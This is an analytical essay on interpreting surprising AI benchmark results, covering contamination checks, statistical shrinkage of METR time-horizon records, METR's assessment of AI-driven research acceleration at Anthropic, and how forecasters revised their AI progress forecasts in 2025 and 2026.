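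Errors in some benchmarks can help show when a model has memorised the answers. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, according to Lee, so a model that scored much above 93% would probably have memorised the faulty answers.

Another check is to leave out the public tasks, which changes METR's time horizons for most models by only 5% to 10% but cuts Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7. Four machine-learning tasks account for most of that drop. Opus 4.5 succeeded on them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100% of the time.

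The evidence that contamination raised Opus 4.6's score is weak, even though its results look like contamination. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that involve optimising code. METR suspects chance, in which case part of the record score came from the task list happening to suit the model's strengths.

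Targeted training is harder to detect, because the model really does get better at the kind of task on the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little gain on other tasks. Kwa makes a similar point about METR's tasks. Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so automatically graded tests tend to make models look better than they are at real work.

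METR's newer tasks fit this pattern. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, though the same update described continued rapid gains on tasks with checkable answers. Targeted training isn't the only possible reason, since designing a good evaluation may be harder.

A forecaster can separate these causes by asking what else the model does well on.

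| Why the score is high | Same questions again | New questions of the same kind | Other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky run | Falls | Falls | No gain |
| Lucky match with the questions | Holds | Falls | No gain |
| Leaked questions | Holds | Falls | No gain |
| Targeted training | Holds | Holds | Little gain |
| Better general ability | Holds | Holds | Gain |

A model may get a high benchmark score because the questions happen to suit it or because they leaked into its training data, and the score alone doesn't show which. A leak can only raise a score, whereas chance differences in how well the questions suit a model lower scores about as often as they raise them. If many models from one developer score lower on new questions than on the original ones and none scores higher, contamination is the better explanation. Questions written after a model finished training can't have leaked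 into it.

### How much of 12 hours to believe

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is a good record to correct for luck, because the noise is large and METR has published its size. Time horizons grow multiplicatively, so the shrinkage formula is applied to their logarithms and errors are expressed as factors.

According to Lee, the previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a time horizon of about 6 hours two months earlier. If time horizons double every four to six months, the expected value after two months is about 8 hours. This may be slightly high, because GPT-5.2's figure was also a record and may have been partly luck. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours implies a typical error of about a factor of 1.9, or 0.64 on the natural log scale.

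No source gives the spread of true levels around the trend, so the forecaster has to assume one. A factor of 1.35, or 0.30 on the same scale, seems plausible. The reliability is then

0.30² / (0.30² + 0.64²) = 0.18,

and the estimate is 8 × (12/8)^0.18, or about 8.6 hours. Of the four hours by which the record beat expectations, the calculation keeps a little over half an hour. If true levels vary more, by a factor of 1.6, the estimate is 9.2 hours. Allowing for the error that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 have in common would also raise it slightly, to about 9.

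These figures are close to the roughly 8 hours that METR got by giving every model the same steepness. They also imply that if METR measured Opus 4.6 on an equally small set of new tasks, the result would have about a two-in-three chance of falling below 12 hours. A retest on the old tasks would probably give a result near 12 hours again, because most of the luck comes from which tasks are in the set.

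## After a jump in capability, do developers return to the earlier trend?

Retesting a model can show how much luck affected its score, but determining whether a jump lasted requires results from later models. Two jumps in AI ability are now old enough to check. The first was a field-wide speed-up that began in 2024, and the second was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the company's trend in April 2026.

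### The speed-up that began in 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested eight curves on held-out results from four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. On the first three, progress sped up compared with a single straight line through the results since 2023.

Across those three measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep, so both the level and the slope of the trend changed.

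Epoch AI couldn't give a precise new rate, because several continuously accelerating curves fit any single measure about as well as two straight lines did. Their forecasts differ greatly, though. Two straight lines imply steady growth from here, while a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity on a finite date.

More frequent releases could have created a false speed-up, because records rise faster when each improvement becomes public sooner. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. In one, it drew a straight line between successive records, so that the number of releases hardly mattered. In another, it kept only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The overall finding held in all four.

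On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of slope could have gone undetected. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so less of the speed-up is likely to carry over to tests that need human judges.

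### The slowdown that was due in 2026

In METR's original trend, time horizons doubled every 7 months. After METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it estimated that they had doubled roughly every 3.5 months for models released since 2024. One forecast from early 2026 was that progress would begin to slow that year and return to a 7-month doubling in 2027, because the faster pace had depended on rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. Developers had started by using only a small share of their training compute for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. Once reinforcement learning took up a large share, it could grow only as fast as the total.

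Even if developers returned to the old growth rate after two years of faster progress, time horizons would stay about eleven times as long as the old trend predicted. Doubling every 3.5 months for two years gives 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old rate.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months, almost the same as in January. The forecast allowed until 2027 for a full return to the earlier trend, and a trend fitted to many models would barely change after a slowdown that began in the autumn. But a forecaster who had expected growth to be visibly slower by late 2026 should have moved their forecast towards the faster rate.

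METR's numbers appear to show the predicted slowdown, but only when measured from an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that was probably too high. That estimate put its time horizon at about 12 hours in February, and the best public models reached 27 hours in the November update. This is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every eight months. Starting from the shrunken estimate of 8.6 hours gives a doubling every five and a half months. Neither figure is a proper growth rate, because the November update used new and harder tasks, and a growth rate requires measuring the old and new models on the same tasks. The difference between the two figures is still a reason to keep some probability on slower growth.

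### Mythos Preview against two trend lines

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch index, called AECI, which includes internal benchmarks. A line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would reach about five months later.

Anthropic also estimated how much its models' capability growth had sped up. When it placed the break in the trend at Opus 4.5, growth was 1.86 times as fast after the break as before, but this rose to 4.28 times when it placed the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. The second figure comes from a line that rests almost entirely on two models two months apart, so it mostly measures how surprising Mythos was.

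Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos and scored 1.0 point above the earlier trend line. This doesn't establish a return to trend, because Opus 4.7 belonged to a smaller class of model and Mythos still scored higher. Testing for a return required later models that beat Mythos.

The same model looked much less remarkable on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI had not yet scored it, but outsiders converted Anthropic's figures and got about 161. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, and the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a forecaster would have expected about 159 by April. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that 161 was probably a little high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

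Todd first suspected that the two indexes contained different tasks, with more coding in Anthropic's. A reader replied that both charts used the same Anthropic data. If so, the charts differ because they compare Mythos with different groups of models. Mythos was far above Anthropic's past models but close to the level expected of the best model from any company, as one would expect if Anthropic had been behind.

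### Todd's explanations and indicators

Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, listed several possible causes. They predict different things about Anthropic's next top models:

| Cause of the Mythos jump | Where the next top models should land |
|---|---|
| Fluke | Back on Anthropic's old line |
| Catching up with rivals | Above the old line, then rising at the field's rate |
| One-time rise in training compute | About 6 points above the old line, rising at the old rate |
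| Faster research, thanks to AI | Further above the old line with each model |

He also considered a fifth possibility, that models were learning general skills of planning and error correction, which would make progress on long tasks speed up by itself. A reader objected that a junior programmer who can handle a several-week task can't necessarily lead a several-year project.

Todd thought that a fluke, catching up or extra compute was the most likely cause of the jump. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. He doubted that faster research was the cause because the speed-up seemed too small. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Mythos made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain at about 1.6 times. Since research also needs computing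 power, Todd estimated that this would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, well short of the three times needed to make six months of progress in two.

He then named five things to watch, which makes his essay unusually easy to check.

Todd expected Mythos's 80% time horizon to reach about 6 hours if its jump was real. The technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. That is 3.4 times the 70 minutes of Opus 4.6, a gain that would take more than six months at a doubling time of 3.6 months but took two. METR's error ranges are too wide for the difference between 4 and 6 hours to mean much, so this indicator is evidence that the jump was not a fluke.

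By early November 2026 the top ECI score was 169, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI then reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174. Extending the earlier trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5 gives about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend. A week later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Luck with one model is a poor explanation, since two companies reached about the same unexpected score. Catching up can't explain it either, because no earlier model had scored higher.

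Todd asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's rate of three or four times a year. Fortune (November 2026), citing a securities filing, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. But revenue was up 47% on the previous quarter, a pace of 4.7 times a year. The latest quarter looks more like a slowdown toward OpenAI's rate, though a shortage of chips to serve customers can also slow revenue growth.

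Estimates of how much AI helps researchers have improved. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put this increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding tools more than doubled a researcher's output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his conclusion. His estimate is still well above the factor of 1.6 Todd relied on.

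The price of renting a chip had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. This is weak evidence for choosing between the explanations, because a rush of customers for coding tools would raise prices whether or not research had sped up.

The ECI scores and Kwa's estimate moved the odds towards a lasting change of slope, and the revenue figure moved them slightly back.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

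The most detailed evidence came in November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

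METR estimated that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was about 13.6 points a year, the new one is about 26, with an interval of 20 to 38. More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

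The interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of doing the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR suggested the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

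A jump looks larger when it follows a weak period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had trailed the best ones on Epoch AI's scale, and that METR acknowledged growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If, hypothetically, Anthropic's normal rate was 20% above its rate in those years, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times (1.9 / 1.2) rather than 1.9. The faster growth would be real, but part of it would stop once Anthropic had caught up.

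Like any other surprising result, the estimate can be shrunk toward the value expected beforehand. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so 1.2 can serve as the expected value. If true speed-ups typically differ from such expectations by a factor of 1.35, and METR's published interval is used as the noise, the reliability is 0.78 and the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.7. If the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better measure of the uncertainty, the estimate falls to 1.6. Either figure is still a large change from the old trend.

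#### What caused the speed-up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and that other factors played a large role in late 2025. This matters for next year's forecast because AI should help more as the models improve.

Much of the support for that split is weak or hidden. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them quickly and because one person's productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. According to METR, much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how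 to combine it.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, concluded that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the gain came because progress had become easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well, and not from more research effort. A forecaster can therefore accept that growth has sped up and still doubt that it will keep accelerating.

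Luisa Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the philosopher Toby Ord made a more specific objection, that Mythos came from a much larger training run and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for such a jump, Ord found growth only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had let it publish. METR said that the unpublished evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

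That reply is fair, but outsiders can accept it only by relying on METR's judgement. They have some reason to do so. According to the commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a large speed-up, so it changed its mind after seeing the evidence. Rodriguez also mentions an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it and came away convinced.

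#### A threshold at exactly two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

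The uncertainty is several tenths either way, so nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic then announced in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed that line. The announcement rests largely on the same kind of data, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as new evidence of faster progress.

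### What the unreleased models changed

The scores of released models alone didn't settle whether capability had jumped once and then returned to its earlier growth rate, or had begun growing faster. Zvi had been sceptical of the single-jump theory, but accepted that the public models could be read as showing one jump at Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after it. METR's data included models that Anthropic had trained but not released. The Indian Express lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026.

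A rough calculation shows why those three mattered. It uses Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 points a year to estimate how far above the old trend line Mythos would be expected to score, and how far above it a model that finished training a year after the supposed change of slope would.

| Explanation | April 2026 (Mythos) | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 5.8 points, then the old rate | 5.8 | 5.8 |
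| 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

In April the two explanations were practically indistinguishable. By October their predictions differed by more than 6 points, but anyone limited to released models would have had to wait for Anthropic's next release to tell them apart. The new scores raised the estimate from 1.7 times, which Anthropic gave in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9 times. The increase is small, but Zvi argues that a single step no longer explains the results once the internal models are included. Ord's mixture of a step and a milder change of slope is harder to rule out.

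Mixing public and internal models can also distort the trend, because the two have different kinds of dates. If a chart dates the old models by their release and the newest by the end of training, which comes two months sooner, fourteen months of progress will appear to have taken twelve, and growth at 1.63 times the old rate will look like 1.9 times. Every model on the chart needs the same kind of date.

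Internal scores also help forecast public ones. A model that finished training in October will probably reach customers in some form within months, so its score is an early sign of where public scores are heading. But a developer can withhold a strong model or release a smaller version, so public scores might rise more slowly even if the developer's research hasn't slowed. METR's visit also covered only one company, so forecasters don't have the same early information about OpenAI or Google.

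### Records can't fall, but leads can

The ECI record is the highest score so far, so a disappointing model can't lower it. If luck raised a record score, the record then stays flat while other models make up the points that came from luck.

A developer's lead is the gap between its best score and its best rival's, and it can disappear in a day. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, 5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI had roughly drawn level, although Fable 5.2 had not changed.

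Part of any lead comes from having released most recently. OpenAI has recently put out a new version about every 52 days, and at 14 points a year the record rises by 2 points in that time. If two equally good developers take turns releasing, each will lead by a point or two after its own launch. Only a lead much larger than that, or one that outlasts the rival's next release, suggests a real difference.

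The same pattern held while Anthropic trailed. Its scores kept rising, and it later recovered its position without a slowdown in the field's record. A forecaster in 2025 could reasonably have shrunk Anthropic's gap to the leader towards the gaps of similar companies. Shrinking its score towards its own old trend, as though the deficit were permanent, would have missed the recovery. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's lead after November 2026. The best single forecast is that its next model will score higher than Fable 5.2 and that its lead over OpenAI will be small or negative for part of the year.

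### Critics of the trend charts

Some critics accept the scores but argue that they are a poor guide to useful work. Using data from inside the companies, Naam calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The time horizons he derives from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. METR's task times are for a generally skilled person, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster, but that explains only part of the gap. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend charts would predict.

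OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a different impression of the same workplace. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both accounts can be right. If success falls with task length along the kind of S-curve that METR uses, those four percentages imply roughly the following task lengths:

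| Month | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% column is extrapolated far beyond the data, so it is only a rough guide, but the pattern is clear enough. At 50% success, task length doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% it hardly changed, because the agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve. Forecasters should expect rapid change in how often AI finishes hard jobs, but much less progress toward the point where people can stop checking short ones.

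Workplace figures are also flawed, because the average success rate depends on which tasks people give agents. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, measured success will understate the gain.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% success threshold and to treating results on software tasks as a sign of general intelligence. Requiring 80% or 95% success would leave many of the old tasks unsolved. A reader replied that a 50% success rate is very valuable when someone reviews the output and discards the failures, but ruinous when the output goes straight to a customer.

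The choice between the 50% and 80% horizons matters less for trends than for any single model as long as the two grow together, but they don't always. The 50% horizon was about ten times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 and at least four times for Mythos, so the two are worth forecasting separately.

Marcus also warns against extending exponential curves, noting that a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep doing so until college. This is a good argument against extending the curve to 2030, but it is little help in forecasting next year because it doesn't show when the growth will stop. METR's doubling time was still under four months in November.

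Others criticize how METR built the chart. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people whose times set the scale were few and drawn from METR's own circles. METR had itself listed several ways in which its tasks differ from real work, including that they are scored automatically and seldom punish mistakes. A uniform error in the human times would not affect a growth forecast, because if every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every time horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would be the same. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would distort the forecast, and METR is least sure of the human times for its longest tasks.

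METR's November update tried to address the complaint about realism by including tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the result. Easily graded tests can also miss progress. According to Rodriguez, METR noted that the rise in Anthropic's mathematics scores had not sped up much while AI was solving famous open problems.

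The Remote Labor Index avoids several of these objections because it gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Marcus guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. These models are later than Mythos, so Marcus may have been right about it. But the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year was on varied commercial work, so it is hard to attribute to tests suited to automatic grading.

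## How well have forecasters revised after surprises?

Forecasters made numerical forecasts for 2025 and 2026 while these jumps were still happening, and some have since publicly scored their own. A single score shows only how close one forecast came. Judging a revision requires two dated forecasts of the same quantity by the same person, plus the outcome, and such sets are rare.

### Forecasts from 2022 and early 2025

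In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests to predict world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI did much better than either group expected:

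| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all the resolved questions, though, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Both groups expected too much of climate technology. The experts thought machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters thought 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

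Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

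Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people took a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mostly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
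|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, expert = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters' largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI concluded from their written explanations that some had ignored the existing trend and others had expected companies not to report high hacking scores.

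The survey also provided a small test of revision. After it opened, OpenAI announced o3, one of the first reasoning models, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 ranked forecasters had answered before the announcement and 275 afterwards. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st overall and 8th among the early forecasters, so only seven of the 40 people ahead of him had answered early. A proportional share would have been about 13, and chance alone would produce seven or fewer only about one time in fifty. The forecasters who had seen o3 seem to have used that information well, though Ajeya Cotra, who forecast a week before the announcement, still came third.

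Forecasters were much worse at predicting revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the level at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Forecasters therefore expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4 from a baseline that was a quarter too low, but it actually grew by a factor of 4.8. Measured in ratios, the outdated baseline and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error. Cotra made almost the same forecast, $17 billion, and wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue.

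### Halfway between two trends

A newer panel should eventually show directly how forecasters revise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public make repeated forecasts. The institute had to revise its first report after critics objected that one question had in effect asked panellists to predict each other's answers.

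Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and scored his own forecasts the following October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| Quantity | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% in September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming contests) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
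| METR's 80% time horizon | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | $225 billion a year | OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July |

Most of the panel's forecasts were less accurate. The typical forecast for the time horizon was 3 hours, and superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was still bad. He forecast 32% for the end of 2026, while the AI Digest's respondents, with at least seven months' less information, had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

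Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier pace, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark more like one from 10% to 12%, although under steady progress it is comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p that the faster trend will last, which would put next year's result G points above the old trend. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then pG points above the old trend. If p is one half, this is the midpoint, and it will miss by G/2 whichever trend holds. The forecaster should therefore expect a miss of that size. The halfway forecast was a mistake only if one half was the wrong probability given what people knew at the time, or if the two trends didn't cover the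 possibilities.

Revising halfway from the historical rate toward the new one doesn't look unreasonable for 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, who had thought about the question in more detail than most, did nearly that in August of that year. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, against about 210 days historically. He thought the data might reflect a one-time jump when o3 came out, with ordinary growth since. He forecast a doubling every 170 days for the next two years, close to the midpoint of 172.5.

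The two trends didn't cover all the possibilities, however. METR's estimate of the doubling time in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is shorter than in either trend, though some of the difference comes from METR's change of tasks. Todd concedes that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. Over two years, doubling times of 210, 135 and 110 days give 3.5, 5.4 and 6.6 doublings. A forecaster who split the odds evenly between the first two would expect 4.4 doublings. One who put 30% on the fastest and 35% on each of the others would expect 5.1, which implies a time horizon about 1.6 times as long.

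Hedging cannot explain the FrontierMath forecast either. In January 2026 the best ECI score was 154 and the best FrontierMath score was about 41%. Cotra estimated that an ECI of 169 would correspond to about 85%. If the log-odds of solving a problem rise linearly with the index, GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 corresponds to about 28%. The table extends the index to the end of 2026 at the recent pace of 15.5 points a year and at half that pace, roughly the rate before 2024.

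| Trend assumed from August 2025 | ECI at the end of 2026 | Implied FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|
| Full return to the old pace | 161 | 64% |
| Halfway | 166 | 79% |
| Faster pace continues | 172 | 89% |

Even a forecaster who was certain of a full return to the old pace should have forecast about 64%, twice Todd's figure. The hedge would account for about 15 of the 62 points by which he missed. The rest probably came from the way he read percentages, though he also says the forecasts were rushed. Cotra's conversion didn't exist in August 2025, so Todd would have had to guess the steepness from other benchmarks, but any plausible steepness gives a number well above 32%.

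Todd's other forecasts fit this explanation. His forecasts of time horizons and revenue, which people usually describe in doublings or multiples, were close or possibly too high. Both of his clear misses were forecasts of benchmark percentages. He writes that he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, which hardly anyone had expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea, so he could have been right about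 FrontierMath and still wrong about open problems.

### Grading a scenario against reality

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, depicts AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027. Because the scenario gives dated numbers, the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, can calculate a pace for each measure, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

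The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. Progress fell most clearly short on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

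The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged and what they are compared with. It is an average across categories, such as compute and revenue. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions would be 75%, and their median 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which had mostly kept pace. The score for time horizons is 1.04 when compared with a typical run of the group's timelines model, but 0.66 when compared with the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

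The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 75% by August 2026, with a range of 70% to 90%. If reality ran at 65% of the scenario's pace for the nine months to December 2025 and at 75% for all 16 months to August, it must have run at about 88% in between. But the group had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about compute. Removing a bad miss raises the average and removing accurate predictions lowers it, so part of the change from 65% to 75% may be due to the different set of predictions.

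The choice of measures to average matters even more. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that OpenAI's workplace results were behind the trend charts and far behind *AI 2027*'s forecasts. A grade based on work inside companies would be much lower than 75%.

The AI Futures Project has also revised its own expectations several times. Measuring these revisions from the dates in its AI 2027 scenario overstates them, because the scenario showed the timing its writers thought most likely (their modal forecast), and their median forecast was later. The group complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers made substantial errors when reporting its new model as a delay.

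The group's main milestone is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. During 2025 the group moved its forecasts for this milestone later. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR had updated its tasks and partly because three new models had continued the fast trend. By August their dates had moved only slightly earlier.

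Kokotajlo based part of his revision on his impression of Opus 4.6, which struck him as so capable that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. He had already used the model's measured time horizon to estimate the shorter doubling time, so he may have counted some of the same surprise twice.

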